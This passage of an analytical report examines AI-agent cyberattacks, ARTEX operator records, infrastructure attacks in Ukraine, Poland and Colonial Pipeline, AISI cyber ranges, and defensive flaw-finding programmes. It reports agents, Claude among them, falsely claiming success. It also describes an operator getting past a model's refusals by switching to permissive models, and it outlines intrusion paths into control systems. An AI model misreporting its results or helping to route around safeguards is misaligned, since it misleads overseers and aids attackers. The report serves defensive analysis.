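Some of the attack's speed may have had little to do with AI. Huntress saw the attackers go through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested an ordinary script working from a list. The same group made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords at eight organisations, and every attempt failed. Several of the group's attacks went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, which is stronger evidence of what agents contributed.

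Press reports also disagree about how many organisations Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, has breached. iAfrica reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, found the group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. But The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) refers to about 140 breached targets. The first account implies a confirmed success rate below 5%, and the second could imply around 70%. The lower figure is safer to use until the difference is explained, because reports of the ConnectWise case also described attempted breaches as successful.

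Good monitoring didn't always help victims. On 21 September, an intruder broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a largely volunteer group that warns organisations about security flaws. Its monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes later, but more than seven hours passed before a volunteer looked at it. DIVD took more than a day to contain the intruder.

### Who was responsible

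The evidence about who carried out an attack can be much stronger or weaker than the evidence about whether they used AI.

| Attack | Who was responsible | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 espionage campaign | Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group | Activity on Anthropic's own service |
| South Korean banks | CrowdStrike blames a Chinese-speaking criminal, with moderate confidence | Prompts and session histories on the attacker's servers |
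| South Korean gang | Police arrested seven suspects | Reports that the gang mostly used ARTEX |
| ConnectWise | Microsoft blames Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | Microsoft's investigation |
| DIVD | Unknown | An account name and numbered files that point to ARTEX |

The DIVD evidence is weaker than the records from South Korea because an intruder could choose a misleading account name. The investigators concluded only that the attacker was "likely" using ARTEX.

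Anyone can obtain ARTEX, so investigators can't infer much from its presence about who is using it. Microsoft says several Chinese and North Korean groups use the tool, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, but criminals use it too. Japanese investigators found it on six servers used to target about 80 businesses, and Microsoft didn't attribute those attacks to Storm-0940, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*.

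Some public claims of AI-driven attacks are unconfirmed because no one has published evidence for them. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Iran had used a Chinese AI model in attacks that cut off refrigeration at French supermarkets. Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) reports that he gave no evidence that the attackers had used such a model, and that Chinese state media denied the claim.

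### What the operators' own records show

The best evidence of how independently agents work comes from criminals who failed to secure their own systems. Check Point, a security company, found ten ARTEX installations with their full databases open, including the operators' instructions and the agents' actions. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) and *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (Spider's Web, 2026) describe three of the campaigns.

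| What the operator wanted | Targets | Duration | What the agents found or took | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 292 | 4 days | 230 security findings | Nothing ($0 earned) |
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | 10 services | About two weeks | More than 300 certificates | 3 certificates |
| Game accounts | 13 websites | About 5 days | More than 190,000 sets of login details | About 6,000, estimated from a sample |

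In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents generated 400,791 messages. Gibson reports that the operator gave them no further prompts after setting the initial goals. Spider's Web mentions one later decision by the operator, which was to let the agents look for more victims themselves when the first attempts brought in no money. The agents therefore had more freedom than they would in AISI's ranges, where the tester chooses the target.

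The agents averaged more than one message a second for four days, far too many for a person to read and approve. The evidence of autonomy is therefore much stronger than in the 2025 campaign, where people approved each major escalation. But the agents judged their own success poorly, sometimes taking a normal reply from a website's software as proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency. Claude had made similar false claims a year earlier.

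These agents might also have scored highly on a test, because they found serious weaknesses and gained access to databases, both of which would count as progress on a cyber range. But none of those findings made the operator any money, which was the goal.

The certificate campaign used about 36 billion tokens, about as many as 360 full attempts on The Last Ones would use. Check Point put the cost of the AI models at $700 to $1,500. The same number of tokens would have cost about $30,600 at the price AISI gave for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Criminals with cheap models can therefore afford far more tokens than testers usually allow, although this campaign produced only three usable certificates.

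Safeguards had some effect but didn't stop the attackers. Three of the ten installations had American models available. Check Point saw refusals only from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

Ten installations are a small sample, and operators who leave their databases open may be less careful than most. State groups probably supervise their agents more closely, because they want particular information and have more to lose if someone notices them. The records show that criminals can leave agents to work alone for days, but not how often attackers do this.

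Google found software called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It used AI models and newly released patches to find flaws in web applications, then wrote exploits and launched them. This leaves organisations less time to install the patches. Google called it the first time it had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Those steps are only part of an intrusion, but Google expects sophisticated attacks that are autonomous from start to finish within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

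### How quick and cheap the attacks are

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested ARTEX in a laboratory, using a version of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 that had no safety restrictions. The agents took over a server running a two-month-old release of GitLab, a program for managing source code, in about 35 minutes and for roughly €2. They also defaced a deliberately flawed training website in about one minute, for less than €0.20.

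It is easy to read too much into these results. The agents had trouble identifying which release of GitLab the server was running, and the 35 minutes are counted from when they knew it. The release had publicly known flaws, and the test covered a single server with no network behind it, so it was closer to a narrow task than to The Last Ones. The Dutch centre itself calls the set-up simple and says that results in real attacks are mixed.

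In a real campaign that overlaps with Storm-0940's activity, attackers typically took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and 15 minutes in the fastest case, according to Google figures reported in @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* (2026). These times don't include getting the first account, so they can't be compared directly with the FBI's figure of under three hours, which starts when the attacker picks a target.

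The same investigations found many failures. Some agents lacked the permissions they needed, endpoint protection blocked others from moving between machines, and some seem to have overwritten each other's work. The failures also left many traces. Google says these frameworks currently sacrifice stealth for speed, so defenders can often detect them, though perhaps too late to stop the attacks.

### Old weaknesses and many more targets

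Officials in several countries have reached similar conclusions about how the attacks work. The UK's NCSC titled its November guidance *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The agency has seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September, some of which breached systems or made services unavailable, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). The attackers mostly exploited default or leaked credentials and misconfigured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

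On 30 November, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA said the frameworks let attackers "operate at a greater speed and scale" but don't change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA didn't name the victims or say how many incidents there had been.

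This agreement is useful evidence, but the warnings aren't fully independent. CISA's alert refers readers to the FBI, the NCSC, Google and Microsoft, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026). The frameworks' emphasis on speed could also bias what investigators see. They can easily catch an agent that guesses passwords thousands of times but may never detect one that quietly uses an unknown flaw. The DIVD intruder used two previously unknown flaws, so attackers don't rely only on known weaknesses.

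Even with these reservations, the cases suggest that the longest task a model can finish is a poor predictor of how many organisations attackers will breach. Suppose one group has an expensive model that can carry out 20-hour attacks and succeeds against 30% of its targets, but the group has time to pursue only ten. It breaches three organisations. A second group has a cheap model with a much shorter time horizon. This model can exploit only simple weaknesses, which it finds at 2% of organisations. If the second group tries 2,000 organisations, it breaches 40.

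Cheap agents also change which organisations attackers target. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to simple automated scans. He says agents make it practical to examine an ordinary company's custom software, old services and forgotten web pages in detail, so being obscure no longer offers much protection.

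The FBI says ARTEX is especially effective against overlooked systems such as supplier portals, and Oxmere has one on its website. A human attacker might have tried a few approaches there and moved on to a more valuable company. An agent can keep trying for days, at little cost, while other agents attack hundreds of other companies.

A longer time horizon still matters when an attacker targets one particular organisation. The second group in the example can't choose its victims, because it only gets into organisations that have made a simple mistake. An attacker set on disrupting a particular power company would have to get through whatever defences that company has, and a model that can sustain a long attack would be much more useful for that.

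## Why would these capabilities matter for critical infrastructure?

To cut off electricity, an attacker who controls a power company's office computers usually still has to reach the operational technology (OT), work out how the process runs, and cause an effect that staff and safety equipment don't quickly reverse. AI tests cover the early steps of such an attack much better than the later ones. But an attack that stays on the office computers can also cause a shortage if the operator stops the service as a precaution.

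### From the office network to a physical effect

An intruder who wanted to ruin the food in Oxmere's warehouse, instead of copying customer records, would need more than administrator rights on the office network. The intruder would also need a connection from the office to the refrigeration controllers, such as a computer that managers use to check temperatures. The intruder would then have to work out which controller cools which room and what would happen if it stopped.

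The harm from stopping the cooling depends on how long recovery takes. If the food stays safe for eight hours and a technician restarts the cooling by hand after three, Oxmere loses nothing. But if the intruder has also damaged the controllers and replacing them takes two days, all the food in the warehouse will spoil.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the US electricity industry centre E-ISAC and the security training organisation SANS, divides such attacks into two stages. The first ends when the intruder gets into the industrial control system, a step that E-ISAC and SANS don't yet count as an attack on that system. In the second, the attacker develops, tests and uses a way to disrupt the process that the system controls.

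AISI's published ranges mostly test the first stage:

| Link in the chain | What it means at Oxmere | Coverage in AISI's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the office network | Taking over administrator accounts | The Last Ones and Zero Energy, without the break-in from outside |
| Connection to OT | Getting from the office to the refrigeration controllers | Cooling Tower |
| Understanding of the process | Knowing which controller cools which room | Cooling Tower, but it's unclear how much understanding it requires |
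| An effect that staff and safety systems don't stop | Keeping the cooling off despite alarms and a technician | No staff respond in any of the ranges |
| Slow recovery | Keeping it off until the food spoils | Scores don't measure how long a service would be down |

### Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They hit all three within 30 minutes of each other, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state actors.

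The attackers had apparently gained access more than six months earlier. They emailed malicious documents to office staff, stole credentials, and used them to enter the networks that controlled the substations. E-ISAC and SANS found no sign that the attackers had exploited a software flaw. The three companies used different control systems, so the attackers had to learn each one. On the day of the attack, they opened circuit breakers through the companies' own control software and took at least 27 substations offline.

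They also made the outage harder to repair. They disabled the devices that relay commands to substations, so operators couldn't close the breakers remotely. They wiped computers and, at one company, flooded the call centre with thousands of calls. E-ISAC and SANS are highly confident that the attackers had tested their methods first, probably on their own equipment.

The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within several hours. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) calls the impact relatively low, comparing the 225,000 customers with a population of over 40 million. That comparison understates the outage because one customer is often a whole household, but even with three people per customer, the attack affected less than 2% of the population.

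E-ISAC and SANS date the whole operation from March to December 2015. Those nine months are calendar time rather than hours of skilled work, but they suggest that preparation took far longer than the final attack. E-ISAC and SANS consider the attackers' strongest capability to be their patient study of the companies' systems and their coordination of several attacks at once, rather than their tools.

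AI agents could take over much of this work. Models already gather credentials and map networks on cyber ranges, and an agent could read the manuals for three control systems much faster than a person. CISA says several people operated the breakers, but one person could run several copies of an agent. Testing the method beforehand would be harder to automate, because someone has to obtain the equipment or build a good simulation of it.

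### Poland, 2025

Ten years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), from the national response team CERT Polska, calls it the first purely destructive cyber attack on the country's energy sector. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos attribute the attack, with moderate confidence, to a different group.

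The results differed between sites. At the farms, the attackers mostly used default passwords to get into the equipment that connects each site to the grid operator, then damaged it. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but losing all 30 farms wouldn't have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

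The attackers had automated at least some of the damage. At each site, they disabled devices in order of network address, and if an attempt failed, they didn't continue to the next device on that part of the network. This looks more like a simple script than an AI agent, which could have noticed the failure and carried on.

The larger heat and power plant serves nearly half a million customers. Suspicious activity there began as early as March 2025, and intruders stole credentials and studied the industrial systems. In December, an attacker tried to wipe the organisation's computers, but endpoint protection blocked the attempt. CERT Polska couldn't confirm that the same group was responsible for the activity in both periods.

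The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with both sites. They began searching that network on 18 December and spent about a week studying the plant's control network. On 29 December, they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

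Plant staff began recovery work at about 7:30 am, roughly half an hour after the attack began, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the controllers and reloaded backups. Customers never lost heat or electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The plant's owner first blamed the shutdown on contractors doing maintenance, and investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

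This attack took 11 days from the first search of the mobile network to the shutdown, far less time than the preparation in Ukraine took. CERT Polska lists 11 steps, and the first nine were for getting into the plant's control network, so most of the steps required ordinary computer skills. The last two required some industrial knowledge, but perhaps not much. To stop a turbine, the attackers had to know which controllers mattered, but not how to run the turbine.

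A cyber attack can cause lasting damage, but doing so would probably require more knowledge. In 2007, Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator in a simulated cyber attack called the Aurora experiment. Nothing comparable happened to the generating equipment in Ukraine or Poland.

### Colonial Pipeline, 2021

The attack on Colonial Pipeline shows that criminals can disrupt an essential service without reaching its industrial controls. Colonial's pipeline runs about 5,500 miles from Texas up the US East Coast and carries about 45% of the region's fuel, according to Breaking Defense (2021). In May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide locked the company's office systems with ransomware, malicious software that makes data unusable until the victim pays.

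Colonial Pipeline itself stopped the flow of fuel about an hour after discovering the attack, according to Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack* (2021). Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* reports that a supervisor ordered the halt to keep the malware from spreading to the network that controls the pipeline, "if it had not already". Because that network was connected to the infected one, the company couldn't be sure that the pipeline was safe to run.

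The shutdown lasted five days and, at 2.5 million barrels a day, stopped the flow of up to 12.5 million barrels of fuel. It caused fuel shortages and higher prices along the East Coast, and the opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-429* refers to the effect on millions of Americans there.

Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom because it expected that to be the fastest way to restart. It had backups, but assessing the damage would still have taken days, according to KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack*. The company ran some sections by hand, but many of the older workers who knew how had been retiring.

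| Attack | Time between known access and the effect | Effect on the public | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, three power companies | More than six months | About 225,000 customers lost power | Several hours |
| Poland, wind and solar farms | At least three weeks at some sites | None | – |
| Poland, larger heat and power plant | Up to nine months | None, because software blocked the attack | – |
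| Poland, smaller heat and power plant | 11 days | None | Short outage inside the plant |
| Colonial Pipeline | No access to OT needed | Fuel shortages across the eastern US | Five days |

Colonial had the longest interruption and probably affected the most people, yet its attackers needed no industrial knowledge. Tests on office networks are directly relevant to this kind of attack. A model that could take over a company like Oxmere might also cause a fuel shortage if the company it attacked ran a pipeline and couldn't separate its office systems from its controls. The size of the shortage would depend mostly on the victim's importance and preparation, which no test of the model can measure.

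### What Cooling Tower tests

Cooling Tower is AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder says power plants and factories use this kind of system. The attack has seven steps and passes through ordinary IT systems as well as industrial ones. As in The Last Ones, the model starts with network access and faces no defenders.

Cooling Tower has seven steps and The Last Ones has 32, but the number of steps is a poor guide to Cooling Tower's length because steps vary a lot in size. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the best attempt on The Last Ones at the time completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. Those steps represented only about six of the 14 hours that the researchers estimated an expert would need, or 43%.

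That study, from March 2026, covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps on Cooling Tower, and no attempt got past the third step. Those models were still the first to complete any steps reliably, but most attempts ended long before the attack could have had a physical effect.

In April, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range. It got stuck on the IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking OT.

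In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed the whole Cooling Tower attack in three of ten attempts. As on The Last Ones, ten attempts give only a rough idea of the true success rate. Two months earlier, the best models had averaged little more than one step, so those failures were a very poor guide to how long the range would remain a useful test.

### Industrial knowledge or general computer skill

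The newer checkpoint's completions show that it had enough industrial knowledge for this range, but not necessarily more than the earlier checkpoint, which might also have finished if it had got through the IT sections.

General computer skill probably explains much of the improvement. The known obstacle was in the IT sections, and the newer checkpoint also did better on The Last Ones, which has no industrial process to disrupt. But the overall success rate can't confirm this, because a model would complete 30% of its attempts if it passed the IT sections 30% of the time and always passed the industrial ones, or if it passed the IT sections 60% of the time and the industrial ones half the time.

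AISI could measure these skills separately by starting some attempts inside the industrial network. It could also change the physical process while keeping the computers the same. If a model had learned only to find a controller and stop it, its success rate should hardly change. A goal such as holding a temperature slightly too high without setting off an alarm would require the model to understand the process much better.

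An attacker may not need that understanding, since the attackers at the smaller Polish plant only stopped the controllers. Some of it is also public. E-ISAC and SANS note that suppliers had posted online details of the equipment that Ukrainian power companies used. Models may therefore already contain a good deal of information about common industrial equipment. They are less likely to contain details of how a particular plant's equipment is connected, which the attackers in both countries had to find out from inside.

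### The UK's November 2026 forecast

The UK's NCSC said in its annual report, *State of the Cyber Nation*, published on 3 November 2026, that criminals are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in attacks on UK infrastructure such as power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* also uses "highly likely", but describes the forecast as a ransomware attack. British intelligence analysts use that phrase to mean a probability of roughly 80–90%.

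The NCSC's 80–90% forecast is about whether attackers will use AI, so ransomware on a hospital's appointment system could fulfil it without harming any equipment. It doesn't give the chance of an AI-caused power cut, which is a much rarer kind of event. The forecast isn't especially bold, since CISA has already responded to attacks by AI agents on US infrastructure organisations.

In June, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had used the same phrase for a slightly different event, saying it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in old infrastructure technology, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. The NCSC's earlier assessment used "realistic possibility" for critical systems becoming more vulnerable, not for attackers using AI, so the stronger phrase doesn't show that the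 agency became more worried.

The NCSC also said in that earlier assessment that infrastructure operators' own use of AI "almost certainly" gives attackers more to target. Adopting AI can therefore increase an operator's risk even if attackers' models stop improving.

Horne is most concerned about China, which he said in November "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against UK infrastructure and is best placed to do so. In June he had warned that adversaries were already establishing footholds that could allow mass disruption in a conflict, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns*. His main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked campaign that got into US infrastructure. An attacker who prepares this way can spend years on the slow parts of the attack chain, so an AI agent's speed matters less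 than its ability to prepare attacks on many more targets.

### Differences between sites

Much of the concern about infrastructure comes from the age of its equipment. Many old systems in sectors such as energy were never meant to be connected to the internet, according to the NCSC's report, as cited in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Some can't support modern security controls, and operators are often slow to patch them.

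Sites also share weaknesses. CERT Polska says the energy industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may give access to several of them. Surveys after the attack found that the mistake in the private mobile network was common in Poland, and CERT Polska believes it is widespread elsewhere. An attacker who works out how to use such a mistake at one site can look for it at others.

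But differences between sites still protect some of them. In Poland, some control computers survived because they had a different administrator password. At the smaller plant, the attackers failed to reach certain motor drives, probably because they hadn't studied the drives well enough. The three control systems in Ukraine slowed the attackers but didn't stop them. AI weakens this protection more than it weakens most others, because an agent can read the manual, notice why an attempt failed, and adjust its approach to each site. The best models already adapted this way on Zero Energy.

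Physical protection is harder for an agent to get around. A pressure relief valve opens when the pressure is too high, regardless of what a computer commands. But the devices that cut off faulty equipment on the grid are often computers, and the Polish attackers disabled some of them at two sites. Spare capacity also limited the danger in Poland, since the grid could have coped without all 30 farms.

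### Recovery when many sites fail

In Ukraine and at the smaller Polish plant, people repaired the damage within hours because they could work by hand or reload backups. These quick repairs are the best reason to doubt that better AI would soon lead to long blackouts. None of the tests shows that a model can keep a service down while trained staff try to restore it.

Manual control works only if an organisation has enough people who know how to use it. Colonial was already losing those people, and staff are even scarcer when many sites fail at once. Suppose a region has five repair crews, each of which can restore one site a day. If attackers disable three sites, the crews can restore them all in one day, but 30 sites would take six days, even if each attack were no more sophisticated.

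Human attackers have already hit about 30 sites at once, but they needed either people to prepare for each site or a script that stopped when something unexpected happened. If an agent cost as little to run as GPT-6.2 Astra did on the Zero Energy range, attempts on 30 sites would cost about $5,000. Real sites would differ from the range, and many attempts would probably fail. But attackers could still cause widespread disruption by disabling more sites than crews could repair in time.

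## Does faster vulnerability discovery favour attackers or defenders?

Suppose a model finds a new flaw in the software behind Oxmere's supplier website. If the software's maker is running the model, the maker can write a fix, and every company that installs it is safe from that flaw, but if a criminal is running the model, Oxmere may lose its customer database. The harm from the flaw depends largely on how long attackers have a working exploit before Oxmere installs the fix.

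### How long a system stays exposed

Suppose a flaw and its fix become public on day 0. The flaw affects an office program and a plant controller at the same company. Staff patch the office program on day 7, but the controller has to wait until day 180, when the plant next shuts down for maintenance.

| System | Fix installed | Exposure if exploits appear on day 30 | Exposure if exploits appear on day 2 |
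|---|---|---|---|
| Office program | Day 7 | 0 days | 5 days |
| Plant controller | Day 180 | 150 days | 178 days |

If AI cuts the time to an exploit from 30 days to two, the office becomes exposed when it wasn't before. The controller was already exposed for five months, and the faster exploit adds 28 days, an increase of only 19%.

Exposure also depends on the number of discoveries. With six such flaws a year and an exploit for each on day 2, the office program is exposed for about 30 days a year, and the controller has about three exploitable, unpatched flaws at any given time.

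In practice, patching can be even slower. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that healthcare organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Those figures are rough because they come from a 2025 press briefing by an official at ARPA-H, a US health research agency. But hospitals, like power plants, run equipment they can't easily switch off for an update.

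Attackers can get exploits much sooner. A patch shows them which part of the program changed, and the exploit_agent software that Google found used new patches this way. In the Dutch laboratory test, agents took over a GitLab release that was two months old. An organisation that patches every 60 to 90 days could easily still be running a release of that age.

### DARPA's contests

Automated repair is older than today's language models. In 2016, the US defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems found, exploited and patched flaws in programs written for the contest.

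Its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source projects. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in C and Java code. The organisers planted flaws in the projects so they could score the results. The counts below come from DARPA (2024) for the semifinal and ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* for the final.

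| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 | 54 |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 | 43 |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Published percentages for the final differ, but all are consistent with 54 flaws found and 43 patched. DARPA says teams found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68% of those they found, but 43 out of 54 is 80%. The 68% seems to be a share of the final's 63 challenges. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the announcement, gives 77% and 61% because it counts 70 known flaws.

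The systems took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, and each completed task cost about $152. They did less well at repairing the real flaws. The slides list 11 patches for Java projects and none for the six real flaws in C projects. This gap matters because C is common in operating systems and industrial controllers.

DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in critical software. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

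### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's models have searched far more software. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, serious flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In April, the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model so they could fix their software before attackers had an equally capable one.

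The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Companies can fix flaws this quickly because they are repairing their own code. Customers of Anthropic's publicly available scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

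Open-source software takes longer, because the finder has to persuade someone else, often a volunteer, to make the repair. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of its open-source findings:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
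| Patched | 629 (12% of those reported) |

The 94.2% confirmation rate is high, but it covers only the one-sixth of candidates that the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritises the most serious candidates, so the rate may be different for the rest. "Valid" also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review.

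Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been the project's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's detailed public ledger lists only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. The ledger probably understates the repairs, because Garrity has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and the company's overall count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same two months. But outsiders can't fully check that count. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected early on that the company was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. Even by Anthropic's own count, maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws it has reported.

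The flaws also tend to be less serious than Claude estimates. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Garrity is less convincing when he argues that the danger was exaggerated because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. A programme that reports flaws privately and gets them fixed first should keep that number low, and victims don't notice every attack.

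### The people who check and repair

By October, Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). If each of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates took two hours to check, 20 people would need more than a year and a half to check them all.

Maintainers are short of time too, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they could design patches. In May, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, compared with 45 minutes in the final of DARPA's contest. Maintainers have to make sure that a patch doesn't break the software for anyone who depends on it, whereas a contest patch only has to satisfy the organisers.

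Anthropic responded with a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck but gives maintainers more work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 of the company's reports. He confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected 19. Nine were still undecided. Even if all nine prove real, only 44% of the reports will have been confirmed. Researchers have searched curl heavily for years, so the rate may be higher for other projects, but the 94.2% figure is a poor guide to the quality of the unreviewed reports a maintainer will receive.

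AISI had a similar experience when it searched its own research platform for flaws. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the model's work cost under £1,000 for the whole project. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it also took the most staff time because only experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered. Letting an agent test the running system gave more conclusive results, because an agent that reaches forbidden data has shown that the flaw is real.

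OpenAI's programme, Patch the Planet, puts more of its effort into repairs. Engineers at Trail of Bits, a security company, check every finding, remove duplicates and write patches. By early November, they had reported 2,055 issues in 72 projects, and maintainers had accepted 472 patches, equal to 23% of the issues, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. That is nearly twice Anthropic's share. The comparison is rough, because these projects volunteered and an "issue" may be less serious than a vulnerability. But a maintainer who receives a tested patch will probably act sooner than one who receives only a description of the problem.

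Anthropic also says it is moving its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August it announced a fund for open-source security with $35 million in Claude credits, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But credits pay for more work by the model, and so far there have been too few people to check that work.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

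PHP is a programming language that about 70% of the world's websites use. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that let an outsider take control of a web server without a password.

People had known about the flaws for at least two years. The *Los Angeles Times* article "How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites" (2026) reports that PHP's security team had considered several fixes, each with drawbacks, and that work stalled because nobody seemed to have a practical way to exploit the flaws. The PHP Foundation has since called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision process and lack of resources.

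Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that in August a researcher at the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit funded by OpenAI and found that the PHP flaws were exploitable. Wiz, another security company, independently reached the same conclusion, also using AI. OpenAI then spent about two months working with researchers and security providers on a fix.

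Defenders did well to get that far before any known attack. But the official fixes covered only recent versions of PHP, leaving over a third of PHP websites without a fix. Fixes for some older versions began to arrive the same day, but more than 800,000 internet hosts run versions too old to ever get one. The FBI advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to take their sites offline, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug*. Government websites in several countries, including the UK, Finland and Japan, went down while staff made repairs.

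The case also suggests that organisations have misjudged some known flaws. Maintainers have to prioritise, and they sensibly put off fixing flaws that look too hard to exploit. If AI makes exploits easier to build, some of those decisions become wrong even though the software hasn't changed. The NCSC's Richard Horne made a similar argument in November, saying that attackers can now find and abuse weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for decades (The News International, *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*).

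### How long defenders' early access lasts

Early access helps defenders because they can search for flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. How long that lead lasts depends partly on how soon someone releases a comparable open-weight model, which attackers can run without monitoring or safeguards.

AISI reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on cyber ranges.

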